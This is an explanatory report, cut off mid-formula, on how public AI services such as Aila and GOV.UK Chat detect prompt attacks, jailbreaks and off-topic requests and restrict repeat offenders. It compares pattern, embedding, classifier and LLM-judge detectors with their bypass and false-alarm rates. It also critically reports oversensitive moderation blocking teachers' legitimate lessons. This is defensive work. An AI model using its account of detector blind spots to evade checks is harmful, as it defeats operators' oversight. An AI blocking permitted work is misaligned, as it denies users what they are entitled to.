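# Detecting misuse in prompts and restricting repeat offenders in public AI services

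## How a public AI service checks what users type

A public AI service is a website or app that lets anyone, or anyone with an account, send requests to a language model. A language model is software that has learned the patterns of written language from a very large body of text and writes a reply piece by piece, repeatedly predicting what should come next. Few organisations that run these services build their own model. Most rent one from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and adapt it to a single job, such as planning school lessons or explaining tax rules. They do much of this through the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is sent to the model with whatever the user types.

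A system prompt steers the model but does not remove any of its abilities. The model behind a lesson planner can still write a cover letter or a limerick, and some users will ask for one. An off-topic prompt is any request outside the service's purpose, whether or not it is harmful. A prompt attack is a message written to make the model ignore its instructions or limits, and a successful one is called a jailbreak. Attacks are possible because the model receives the operator's instructions and the user's message as one run of text, and nothing guarantees that it will prioritize the operator's instructions.

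Many operators check each message before the model receives it. This is called input threat detection, and the component that does it is the detector. The detector may be a list of suspicious patterns, a second language model, or a classifier, which is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort messages into kinds. Operators often also check what the model has written, which is called output moderation.

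A detector's false alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages it flags, and its bypass rate is the share of misuse attempts it fails to flag. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 40 of 50 misuse attempts, its false alarm rate is 2% and its bypass rate is 20%. Either rate is not much use alone, since a detector that flags every message has a bypass rate of zero.

A third party can hide hostile instructions in a document or web page that a model then processes for an innocent user. This threat often has a similar name to misuse by users, but it needs its own defences, and blocking the user would punish the victim.

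The operators of two British services, Aila and GOV.UK Chat, have published enough about their checks to show how each service handles a message from start to finish. Both services retrieve their reference material from official collections, not from the open web, so most of what their detectors check comes from users.

### Aila: from a teacher's request to a lesson plan

Oak National Academy, an arm's length body of England's Department for Education, publishes free curricula and lesson materials. In September 2024 it launched Aila, an AI assistant that helps teachers plan lessons for pupils aged 5 to 16. According to *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, Oak's official transparency record for the tool from December 2024, Oak did not design Aila for pupils, for teachers outside the UK, for teachers' other paperwork or as a general chatbot.

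When a teacher asks Oak's lesson planner for a lesson on cannabis for 14-year-olds, Oak has already written much of what the model receives. The system prompt runs to 9,000 words, according to Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026). It describes the task and the format and tone of the reply, and includes a check for Americanisms. The software adds the current state of the lesson plan and any existing Oak lesson the teacher has picked as a starting point. The prompt also sets out what is suitable for schools. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) explains that, on cannabis, the prompt steers the model towards the drug's effects and its legal and social consequences, in line with the health education curriculum for ages 11 to 16. A detector for a lesson planner therefore has to allow words that would look alarming in most other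 places.

Oak bought its detector from an outside supplier, which Oak National Academy's *AI Safety Policy* (2025) names as "Lakara.AI", evidently a misspelling of Lakera, a security company. Oak tested the software on outside datasets and on its own, then adjusted it to raise both its sensitivity (the share of real threats that it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless messages that it lets pass). Sensitivity is 100% minus the bypass rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false alarm rate. The policy gives no figure for any of these rates. Clark and colleagues describe prompt attacks as the main concern, but according to Searle (2025), in *Building AI that's safe for the classroom*, the detector also targets attempts to use Aila for anything other than making lessons and resources for UK schools, which would include many harmless off-topic prompts.

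If the detector flags a message, the message goes to Oak's internal moderation system instead of the model. The system logs it for staff to review, and Oak blocks users whose messages the detector flags repeatedly. Otherwise, the message goes to the model along with the system prompt. In December 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. By late September 2026 Oak National Academy described Aila as "built to use Chat GPT", without naming a version, and said it was evaluating other models. Aila was still free and in public beta testing.

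The model returns its reply as structured data, which the software adds to the lesson plan. A second check then begins, run by what Oak calls the Independent Asynchronous Content Moderation Agent. This is a separate instance of a language model that receives only the lesson text, not Aila's instructions or the teacher's messages, so nothing in the conversation can influence its scores. "Asynchronous" means that it runs alongside the chat without making the chat wait.

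In the version that Clark and colleagues describe, the agent scores each section of the lesson from 1 to 5 in several categories, where 5 means no concern, and writes a justification. A score of 4 or lower in a "content guidance" category, such as violence or discriminatory language, shows the teacher a warning. A score of 4 or lower in a "toxic" category, such as the creation of weapons, blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff. Oak deliberately made the agent oversensitive because five-year-olds may see the material, and accepted that it would block some good lessons.

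The agent checks sections as Aila produces or changes them, which fits the expectation in the Department for Education's *Generative AI product safety standards* that filtering should continue throughout a conversation. But Oak's own evaluation includes an example of how checking this early can block an acceptable lesson. The agent may rate a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" as toxic because of its title, which ends the session before the rest of the lesson is written. The finished lesson might have been religious studies for 15- and 16-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons, a topic that is on an exam syllabus and would have needed only a warning. When Clark and colleagues ran the agent on completed lessons, its ratings often differed from the original ones.

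Oak has since added a category of "highly sensitive" topics that Aila blocks outright. Oak National Academy's *Aila's safety guardrails* lists seven, including first aid, specific laws, ongoing wars and self-harm. For several of these, Oak says it worries that the model will get the facts wrong. A teacher who is blocked this way has done nothing improper and can plan a different lesson, and anyone who thinks a decision is mistaken can contact Oak's staff. A block by the moderation agent is therefore poor evidence of misuse, at least until someone checks the category.

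The last check is the teacher, whom Oak expects to review everything before it reaches a classroom. This protects pupils from the model's mistakes but not from deliberate misuse, because the user misusing the service is also the one reviewing its output.

### GOV.UK Chat: from a question to an answer

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions about topics such as tax, benefits and driving using only published government guidance. After two public pilots, it opened the tool to GOV.UK app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). Users opt in and sign in with the government's One Login account (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026)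 still described the tool as experimental in August.

The simplest kind of detector is a list of patterns. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's official transparency record from October 2025, describes a chatbot that checks every question this way first. The software uses regular expressions, which are short formulas describing the shape of a piece of text, to find common forms of personal data. For example, it treats characters on either side of an @ sign as an email address and sixteen digits in a row as a bank card number. If it finds a single match, it rejects the question and tells the user. Only questions that pass go into the database, where they stay for 12 months. Most of the people this check stops have probably just typed in their own details, such as a phone number, and are not misusing the service.

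The next two steps both use a language model. In the jailbreak check, the software sends the question to the model with instructions to judge whether it is a jailbreak attempt, and the model returns either pass or fail, according to the developers' manual page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. In question routing, the model sorts questions by what the user wants and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, because a greeting, a request for personal advice and a question that official guidance can answer each need different treatment. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes both steps but does not give their order.

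Routing lets a service handle off-topic prompts without flagging them as misuse. When someone asks GOV.UK Chat for something it cannot provide, the router can recognise the request as out of scope, and the user gets a reply that suggests a way forward. Aila's detector, as Searle describes it, covers attacks and off-purpose use together. A service that plans to count flags against users has good reason to separate the two, since only attacks suggest bad intent.

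If guidance can answer the question, the software then searches for relevant passages. In October 2025 the searchable collection held roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into about 700,000 pieces. Amazon's Titan embedding model turns each piece and the question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software retrieves the closest matches, favouring current and authoritative documents. It passes these to the main language model, whose system prompt instructs it to answer only from the guidance supplied and to cite its sources.

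Before the user sees the answer, another call to a language model compares it with a numbered set of rules, which cover such things as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The call returns either a clean verdict or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke, and the service shows the answer only if it passes. The developers added this stage in July 2024, after red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses) exposed problems that they did not think they could fix by rewording the system prompt. According to their decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), a separate model call for each rule would have been more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. They chose a single call for all the rules, which had shown good accuracy in tests and could be finished before the first pilot. They noted that they would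 have to watch for false positives once real people were using it.

The output check also limits how the service can display answers. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users liked a version that displayed each answer as the model wrote it, as most commercial chatbots do. Adopting it would mean redesigning some of the guardrails, presumably because the output check has to run on a complete answer.

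GOV.UK Chat ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025. By March 2026 the team referred only to "Anthropic's Claude models", on Amazon's Bedrock platform, and had built the system so that it could move to newer models. Most of the other code is open, but the team keeps the prompts private because its own jailbreak tests had shown that they would give an attacker "a significant advantage", according to the decision record *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Oak, by contrast, published Aila's system prompt with the rest of its code so that other organisations building tools for schools could reuse the work.

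### What each check can catch

An input check runs before the model does anything. It saves the computation needed to generate an answer, can keep personal data out of storage, and, when it works, prevents harmful text from being generated. It also helps an operator restrict repeat offenders because it examines what the user did. If someone sends a prompt attack and the model declines, an input check can still flag the attempt, while an output check would find only a harmless refusal.

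The weakness of checking prompts is that the service must judge a request before the model answers it. A model can respond to an innocent question with an invented fact, a political opinion or personal advice that the service should not give, and checking the question would not reveal this in advance. Similarly, the request for the cannabis lesson is proper, but whether the lesson is proper depends on what the model writes.

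An output check examines the result, however the user phrased the request, so it can catch some of what the detector missed. For example, the Government Digital Service says that if the pattern check misses personal data and the data appears in the answer, the response guardrails will "very likely" find it and withhold the answer. Aila's agent never receives the user's words, so a message written to mislead Aila cannot mislead the agent directly. However, without those words the agent cannot tell an attacker from a religious studies teacher whose lesson title looks suspicious.

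Harmless off-topic use can also get through. None of the categories that Aila's agent blocks would include a cover letter, so only the system prompt and the input check could prevent one.

Using both checks lowers the number of attacks that succeed. If a detector missed 20% of attacks and an output check missed 10% of the harmful answers that followed, at most 2% of attacks would get through, provided that the two checks' misses were independent. They probably aren't, particularly where both checks rely on similar language models, which may share blind spots, so the benefit is likely to be smaller than this calculation suggests. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts that the team counted in its pilots. Even so, after an IT security review and separate assessments by the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing AI systems, the Government Digital Service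 acknowledged that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

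## Deciding what counts as misuse

An operator has to decide which messages to flag before it can build, buy or evaluate a detector. This is hard because the messages it would rather not answer have little in common. Some come from attackers, and others from people who are bored, curious, upset or planning a lesson on a difficult subject.

At least five kinds of message need different treatment. The table gives an example of each that a lesson-planning tool for teachers might receive. A strike is a flag that the operator records against a user and that counts towards a restriction.

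| Kind of message | Example | Suitable response | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but off-topic | A request for a cover letter | Explain what the service does and suggest something it can help with | No |
| Prompt attack | An order to ignore the system prompt | Block the message and log it for staff | Yes |
| Harmful request | A request for instructions for making a weapon | Refuse | Yes, if the intent is clear |
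| Sign of distress | A teacher's worried account of what a pupil has disclosed | Direct the user to people who can help | No |
| Legitimate question on a sensitive subject | A request for a lesson on the ethics of nuclear weapons | Answer, with a warning if the material needs care | No |

With a single "misuse" label, the operator would have to respond to all five in the same way. If it blocks the message and counts a strike, a teacher who asks for three cover letters ends up with the same record as someone who tries three prompt attacks, and a person who writes about self-harm is accused of misuse. If the operator softens the response to spare those users, attackers can keep trying without penalty. The number of flags also becomes harder to interpret, since a rise could come from an attack or from students starting a sex education unit.

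Some messages belong to two kinds, such as when someone in distress asks for dangerous information. The service should still withhold the information, but it should probably offer help first, and there is no good reason to add a strike.

### Off-topic relative to a system prompt

Whether a prompt is off-topic depends on the service that receives it. A request for Python code is routine for a coding assistant but out of place in a chatbot about healthcare policy. This example comes from *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), which describes work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). The paper calls a prompt off-topic if it is "irrelevant to the domain or scope specified in the system prompt".

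In their notation, the detector is a function F(S, U), where S is the system prompt and U is the user's prompt. F equals 1 if U is off-topic relative to S, and 0 otherwise, so the result depends on both prompts. For example, if S describes a lesson planner, a limerick about photosynthesis is arguably on-topic, but a limerick for a sister's birthday is not. Both are on-topic if S describes a poetry tutor.

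The operator has already written S, so they don't need to list forbidden subjects, and one detector can serve many services. GovTech trained classifiers on this basis.

This definition depends on how specific the system prompt is. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that it loses its meaning when the system prompt is something like "Chat about anything", which excludes nothing, so F would be 0 for every message. Many real services have a purpose that is broad but still has limits. If an assistant is meant to help civil servants with their work, it is unclear whether a cover letter for an internal promotion counts. Relevance excludes few requests to a service this broad, so its operator has to define misuse by what a request would do or how the user behaves.

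Relevance is also a poor guide to harm. Most harmful requests to a narrow service are off-topic, so Chua and colleagues use their off-topic detector to catch jailbreaks and harmful prompts too. But the detector gives a request for a weapon and a request for a birthday limerick the same value, 1, so it doesn't help an operator decide whom to restrict.

The opposite error is worse, because a harmful request can be on-topic. In *EduZone*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models for schools by having a language model write messages as a teacher or pupil, hiding a harmful aim inside a plausible classroom task. Many of these messages would be relevant to a lesson planner's purpose, so a relational detector that worked as intended would let them through. The relational definition suits the first row of the table, but the other rows need their own definitions.

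### Aila's categories for sensitive subjects

Oak National Academy now sorts content from its lesson planner, Aila, into four groups: safe, content guidance, highly sensitive and toxic. These categories apply to the lessons that the model writes, not to teachers' messages, but Oak faced the same problem of separating a sensitive subject from a harmful use of it. Material on mental health challenges such as depression gets a content guidance warning. Any discussion of self-harm or suicide is highly sensitive, and Aila refuses to plan the lesson. Content that encourages self-harm is toxic, and users who repeatedly trigger toxic blocks lose their accounts.

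A "highly sensitive" block does not mean the teacher did anything wrong, since Oak accepts that these topics may suit a classroom. Oak worries that the model might stereotype or misrepresent people, as well as make factual errors, so Aila refuses lessons on the history of homosexuality and gender identity. A history teacher who wants a lesson on the decriminalisation of homosexuality, for example, has to plan it without Aila. Aila also blocks lessons on ongoing wars, but only shows a warning for other conflicts since 2009. For some topics Oak suggests another source, such as the British Red Cross for first aid.

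Oak did not always keep this group separate. In the version that Clark and colleagues describe, "toxic" covered content that was "highly sensitive or harmful", and users who repeatedly tried to plan toxic lessons were blocked. The current guidance mentions account blocks only under "toxic", so on paper a teacher no longer risks a block by asking about a subject that Aila cannot handle.

Clear categories do not help much if the software applies them too early. Aila, for example, may block a religious studies lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" because of its title. The category's wording adds to the problem, because Oak's current definition of toxic weapons content includes anything that "describes" the use of weapons. Read literally, that would cover a history lesson on Hiroshima.

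The teacher loses access to the lesson and reasonably tries again with the same title. The system may count this as a repeated attempt to plan a toxic lesson, and repeated attempts lead to a block on the account. Clark and colleagues responded to the problem by running their tests section by section, as the live agent does. This made the tests more realistic but doesn't help the teacher. It would probably help to ask for the subject and the pupils' age before scoring the title.

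Oak would rather its agent flag too much than too little, both because of the pupils' age and because the agent does not always classify the same content the same way. Oak plans to reduce false alarms later while keeping sensitivity high.

This argument is strong for warnings. An unnecessary warning takes up a few seconds of a teacher's time, and several of Oak's fifteen content guidance categories are as mundane as "equipment required". The argument is weaker for blocks, because the teacher reviews every lesson before pupils see it and could reject a bad one, whereas a wrongly blocked teacher loses the work. It hardly applies to strikes, since counting a mistaken block against a teacher protects no pupil. Nobody outside Oak knows how often Aila makes these mistakes. Clark and colleagues had 45,000 lessons from real users and reviewed examples from each category with subject experts, but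 they do not say how many acceptable lessons the agent had blocked.

### Distress and other unclear messages

A detector that can only allow or block messages cannot respond suitably to a person in distress. *EGS* (Fei, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a third option for services used by school pupils. Its system allows low-risk messages, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to a small language model, which sorts them into seven scenarios, such as mental illness, bullying or dangerous substances. A default covers messages that fit none of the seven. Each scenario has its own instructions for the main model on what to refuse, which risks to explain and what to offer instead, such as emotional support.

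If a teacher asks Aila for advice about a particular child, Aila declines, and Oak National Academy tells the teacher to report any concern to the school's safeguarding lead. Oak classes these requests as "highly sensitive", so they carry no penalty under the guidance.

The evidence for the third route, redirection, is mixed. On harmful prompts from an education benchmark, Fei and colleagues report that their system raised the share of replies that refused, explained the risk and offered a safe alternative from 63% to 98%. On a stricter test, which measured clear refusal and usable harmful detail, only 64% of replies refused clearly, up from 33%, and 36% received the worst possible risk score. The gap between the two tests suggests that redirection is a poor substitute for refusal when a request is plainly harmful, though it makes more sense when the intent is unclear.

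The third route can also affect people who do not need it. Fei and colleagues count among their successes a reply to a user who asked for urban horror stories. The system warned that such stories can cause anxiety and disturb sleep, and suggested talking to family, teachers or a counsellor. A teenager who only wanted a ghost story would find this baffling, and might take the same advice less seriously when they needed it.

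### How general-purpose models handle education rules

An operator might hope to buy a moderation model that comes with its own list of harms instead of defining misuse itself. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such models in eight fields, including education. For education, it used 150 rules from nine organisations, including UNESCO, the International Baccalaureate and California State University. Language models wrote messages that broke each rule, then changed them as little as possible to make them legitimate, giving 9,270 prompts in all.

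Kang and colleagues summarise each model with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are violations) with the share of violations caught. The table shows seven of the models, with each model's false alarm rate given as a simple average across the nine organisations.

| Model | F1 (out of 100) | Bypass rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 80.0 | 16% | 26% |
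| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 77.9 | 32% | 3% |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 69.4 | 35% | 19% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 56.7 | 56% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 46.0 | 56% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 33.5 | 77% | 2% |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 3.3 | 98% | Under 1% |

Thirteen of the 19 models missed more than half of the violations. Since half of the prompts were violations, a detector that flagged every message would have an F1 score of about 67, and only five models beat that. F1 can also mislead a buyer. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged legitimate messages slightly more often than violations, which makes it useless for this job, though its F1 is higher than Llama Guard 4's. Granite Guardian has the best F1, but it flagged a quarter of the legitimate messages.

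Real users would probably set off fewer false alarms than this, because every legitimate prompt in the test was a close copy of a violation. The rules also don't suit a British lesson planner well. Several of the organisations are universities or medical bodies, and many of the rules concern cheating, privacy or bias, which a general-purpose model may not have been trained to detect.

Newer results support that last explanation. Fei and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of 83 on a benchmark of children's conversations with AI and 65 on their own education dataset. The scores are not strictly comparable because the mix of prompts may differ between benchmarks, but a range from 33.5 to 83 for one model suggests that its score depends heavily on whose definition of a violation it has to match.

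Park and colleagues tested this more directly by giving moderation models a written list of education risks. They ran 260 of their disguised requests and counted how often the service's reply fulfilled the hidden aim. With no moderation model, 41.8% succeeded. Google's ShieldGemma reduced this to 35.6% with its standard policy and to 11.7% with the education list. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 34.5% and 19.6%. On academic misconduct, ShieldGemma's standard policy made no difference, while the education list cut the success rate from 53.8% to 16.9%. All 260 requests were adversarial, so the test could not measure how many honest requests the education list would block. A rule against ghostwriting might easily block a pupil who wants feedback on an essay.

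Park and colleagues also tried changing only the system prompt. Telling the model that it was an educational assistant lowered the success rate by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 18.8 points when they added safety instructions and the full list of risks. The operator evidently has to spell out what the service's purpose means as well as state it.

### Writing rules that a detector can apply

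According to *BARRED* (2026), models trained on a fixed list of harms need retraining before they can apply an operator's own policy, while models that are given the policy each time are slower, more expensive and less accurate than ones trained for the task. Models of the second type also may not follow the policy they are given. *SingGuard* (2026) addresses this by training a model on the same content under different policies, relabelling the content for each policy so that the model cannot rely on remembered categories.

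Operators can make misuse easier to detect by writing good rules. Chua and colleagues first describe the intended uses and the misuse, then list awkward cases such as very short or vague messages, messages in several languages and attempts to get around the scope. Kang and colleagues split any rule that contains two ideas, merge rules that overlap and write each one to prohibit a single action. Separate rules are also easier to check. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read policies, tests whether a model can identify the individual rules that a conversation breaks, since this gives an operator more information than the label "unsafe".

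For a lesson planner, a rule on weapons might read: "Flag a message that asks how to make, obtain or use a weapon. Do not flag a request for a lesson on the history, law or ethics of weapons. If the message gives only a title, ask for the subject and the pupils' age." Under this rule, the service asks the religious studies teacher a question instead of blocking the request, and it does not flag the lesson on Hiroshima.

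Any change to the rules also makes old labels unreliable. After Oak separated "highly sensitive" from "toxic", a lesson that reviewers had marked as toxic might belong in either group, so someone would have to review it again before using it to train or test a detector.

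## Building the detector

A rule like the one on weapons takes effect only when software applies it to each message. Operators can choose among several methods, and the ones that cost least to run need the most preparation. Whoever writes a list of forbidden phrases has to guess what misuse will look like, and a classifier needs thousands of labelled examples. A second language model needs only a description of what to flag, but the operator pays to run it on every message. Many services combine methods. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses patterns to detect personal data and a model to check for jailbreaks.

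### Keyword and pattern rules

The software compares each message with a list of words, phrases or regular expressions and flags any message that matches. This is practically free and adds no noticeable delay. The same message always gets the same verdict, and staff can see which rule it matched, which helps when a user complains.

Pattern matching suits the Government Digital Service's check for personal data because email addresses and card numbers have fixed formats. Even there it is crude, since it would presumably also reject a question containing a 16-digit reference number.

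Keyword rules can block harmless prompts and miss misuse. A rule that flags the word "bomb" would stop a teacher planning a lesson on the Blitz, while a request for a cover letter that will be misused need not contain any suspicious words. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the online safety nonprofit ROOST, says that rules handle clear-cut cases such as keyword matches well but can struggle with satire, coded language and fine distinctions in a policy.

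Adding another phrase after every miss soon makes the list hard to predict. The Government Digital Service says it cannot make ad hoc fixes for particular queries anywhere in GOV.UK Chat, because the tool covers so much guidance. Rules are best kept for the few things that are never legitimate, with another method handling the rest.

### Similarity between embeddings

An operator can also look for off-topic prompts with the embedding technique that GOV.UK Chat uses to find guidance. The software turns the system prompt into a list of numbers once, does the same with each message as it arrives, and measures how close the two lists are. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

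cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their geometric lengths. The result is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The service flags any message whose similarity to the system prompt falls below a chosen cut-off. This method requires no training and only one small calculation per message.

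Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same things, not whether one is a proper request under the other. "Make it shorter" is a valid message to a lesson planner, but it has almost nothing in common with a system prompt about curricula. A prompt attack that mentions pupils and lessons may look close. A long system prompt probably makes the problem worse, since everything in Aila's 9,000-word prompt about tone, format and Americanisms would have to go into one list of numbers.

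In tests at GovTech, Chua and colleagues found that cosine similarity missed 58% of off-topic prompts, although only 3% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. They also stored three on-topic and three off-topic examples and classified each new message by the examples closest to it, which cut the share of off-topic prompts missed to 37%. Six examples is very few, and more might have helped.

### Training a classifier: GovTech's method

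A classifier can learn which differences matter if it has enough labelled examples. GovTech wanted its detectors to be ready before a service launched, when no real messages existed, so Chua and colleagues had a language model write the examples.

They began with the written definition of "off-topic" and a list of awkward cases. They then had GPT-4o write system prompts for many kinds of service, with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. To vary the examples, they changed the subject and style of the system prompts, the length and language of the user prompts, the random words that seeded each request and the settings that control how predictable the model's writing is. This produced more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic, although most experiments used only about 17,000 pairs for training and validation. An operator following the method can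 remove duplicates and poor examples with simple rules or by hand.

Each training example consists of a system prompt S, a user prompt U and a label of 1 (off-topic) or 0 (on-topic). The classifier produces a score p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to bring its scores as close as possible to the labels. Chua and colleagues built two versions, each on top of a small existing language model.

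The bi-encoder uses an embedding model with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to convert S and U separately into numbers. Extra layers, trained for this task, then adjust the two results and let each draw on the other. The software condenses each result into a single list, joins the lists and passes them to a final layer that produces p. The embedding model's output for the system prompt is the same every time, so an operator could store and reuse it.

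The cross-encoder joins S and U into one text before processing either, so every word of the message can affect how the model represents every word of the system prompt, from the first layer to the last. According to Chua and colleagues, this is typically more accurate for short texts. But the cross-encoder has to reprocess the whole system prompt for each message, and it can handle less text.

In the experiments, the bi-encoder received at most 1,000 tokens of each text. A token is a word or part of a word, so 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words. This limit would cut more than nine-tenths of Aila's system prompt, so Oak would have to write a short statement of scope for the detector to use instead.

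The last step is to choose a threshold t and flag every message with a score above it. A low threshold catches more off-topic prompts but also refuses more legitimate ones. Typical values, based on GovTech's internal user studies, are between 0.4 and 0.6.

### How well GovTech's classifiers worked

Chua and colleagues tested their classifiers and several simpler methods on 17,201 synthetic pairs kept out of training. The bypass rates and F1 scores in the table come from their 2024 results. The false alarm rates are estimates calculated from the published precision and bypass rate, assuming that half of the test pairs were off-topic, as in the full dataset.

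| Method | F1 | Bypass rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 0.97 | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4o Mini asked for a verdict | 0.97 | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests, no detector | 0.95 | 3% | 6% |
| Six stored examples | 0.75 | 37% | 4% |
| Cross-encoder, before GovTech's training | 0.68 | 7% | 82% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.59 | 58% | 1% |

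Cosine similarity and the trained cross-encoder raised false alarms at about the same rate, but cosine similarity missed 58% of off-topic prompts, compared with 1% for the cross-encoder. The training made more difference than the design, because the same cross-encoder without that training flagged about four-fifths of the legitimate messages.

These figures overstate how well the trained classifiers would work in practice. GPT-4o wrote the test pairs from the same kind of instructions as the training pairs, so any patterns in its writing appear in both. It also supplied the labels, since it wrote each prompt to be either on-topic or off-topic. A high score therefore shows that a classifier reproduces GPT-4o's labels, which a real operator may not agree with. Synthetic off-topic prompts also tend to be obvious, such as a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare chatbot. A civil servant's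 request for help with an internal job application is harder to classify, and a model told to write clear examples of each kind is unlikely to produce it.

Chua and colleagues tried to rule out the influence of GPT-4o's style by testing the classifiers on pairs written by other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both classifiers still had an F1 of 0.99. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1, the cross-encoder missed 6% of off-topic prompts and the bi-encoder missed 10%. The published F1 for the bi-encoder on the Llama pairs is 0.99, but its precision and recall give 0.93. These results suggest that the classifiers don't rely heavily on GPT-4o's style. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers can handle harder prompts, because another model with similar instructions is likely to write similarly easy cases.

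Scores fell on prompts from outside the project. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmless prompts and jailbreak attempts, the cross-encoder's F1 was 0.72 and the bi-encoder's was 0.83. The bi-encoder also did better on three collections of harmful prompts, missing between 1% and 14% of them, while the cross-encoder missed between 17% and 26%. An operator who relied on the main synthetic test would have picked the cross-encoder, which did worse on every outside set.

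The JailbreakBench result is hard to interpret, though, because Chua and colleagues paired the outside prompts with random system prompts from their own data. A harmless question about cooking is off-topic for a chatbot about legal documents, so a perfect off-topic detector would flag it and be marked wrong. The pairing has the opposite effect on the harmful collections, since a request for a weapon is easy to flag when sent to a tax chatbot. The results do not show whether a detector would flag the same request if someone disguised it as a lesson.

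The speed figures are less open to doubt. On an Nvidia Tesla T4, a modest data centre chip, both classifiers took about 0.03 seconds per pair, or roughly 2,000 pairs a minute. GOV.UK Chat users wait more than ten seconds on average for an answer, so they would not notice the delay.

GovTech has used the off-topic detector internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real messages after launch and retraining the detector on them, but they give no results from real users.

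GovTech doesn't rely on this detector alone for attacks. Its *Features & Roadmap* describes Sentinel, a service that offers government applications a library of detectors. In GovTech's sample output for Sentinel, a message has a jailbreak score of 0.98 and an off-topic score of 0.29. With a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, the off-topic detector would have let the message through. The sample may be only an illustration, but it fits the case for detecting attacks and off-topic requests separately.

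### Asking a second language model

An operator can send each message to a language model with instructions on what to look for, instead of training a classifier. In GovTech's test, GPT-4o Mini did nearly as well this way as the trained classifiers, but raised more false alarms. This kind of detector is also quick to change, because the operator only has to edit the instructions.

GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check returns no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. If the check blocks too many legitimate questions, the developers have to reword its instructions or change the model. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, they can paste guardrail prompts into Anthropic's workbench, a tool for testing prompts, and ask the model to explain its answer. This helps them find problems, though the model's explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

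Checking answers is more complicated because an answer can break many different rules. *Output guardrails* reports that the developers put all of the rules into a single call to save time and money, accepting the risk that one long, complex prompt might fail. They postponed the question of whether the order of the rules in the prompt mattered.

The team also considered a model fine-tuned on synthetic examples. They expected it to be accurate, but it would have needed a large training set and retraining. They did some preliminary work on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but did not continue, and noted that they would therefore have no evidence-based comparison.

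The developers were more worried about false alarms than about missed answers, which they considered acceptable in a closed pilot. That reasoning no longer applied once the tool opened to everyone with the GOV.UK app, but the manual still described a single combined check in April 2026. OpenAI has since found that adding more policies to one prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy in its policy-reading model. A combined check is still a reasonable way to save money, but an operator that wants to count strikes should keep the jailbreak check separate, as GOV.UK Chat does.

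Some suppliers offer this method ready-made. In OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts*, the operator names a model, describes the service's scope in a sentence or two and sets a confidence threshold, which is 0.7 in the example. The sample result has a confidence of 0.85, above the threshold, but the message is not flagged. The score may therefore measure how sure the model is of its verdict, on-topic or off-topic, rather than how likely the message is to be off-topic. GovTech's score p has a clearer meaning. On the synthetic test data, roughly nine in ten pairs with a score near 0.9 were off-topic, although this would not hold on a real service where far fewer than half of the messages are off-topic.

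OpenAI says its jailbreak check can include up to the last ten turns of a conversation because some users build up an attack gradually. This catches attacks that a check on single messages would miss, but makes each check longer. A sample result from OpenAI shows 1,290 tokens for one check. At that rate, a service with 100,000 messages a day would use 129 million tokens a day on this check.

The verdict can also depend on details unrelated to the user's message. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how sensitive a judging model is to the phrasing of its instructions. In one task, the model must decide whether a reply is relevant to the conversation, and the instructions call it "an expert judge" in one version and "a binary classifier" in another. An operator should therefore test any change of wording or model as if it were a new detector.

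Like the model it protects, the checking model receives the operator's instructions and the user's message together, so an attacker's text may influence its verdict. A small classifier can also make mistakes, but it has no instructions for a message to override.

### Reading the main model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as its input, whereas the previous methods all add something outside that model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for each token when it processes a message. They carry information about the text that the model will use to write its reply.

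To build one, the developer runs labelled messages through the main model, saves the activations from a chosen layer, often at the last token, and trains the classifier to separate misuse from legitimate messages. The simplest version computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

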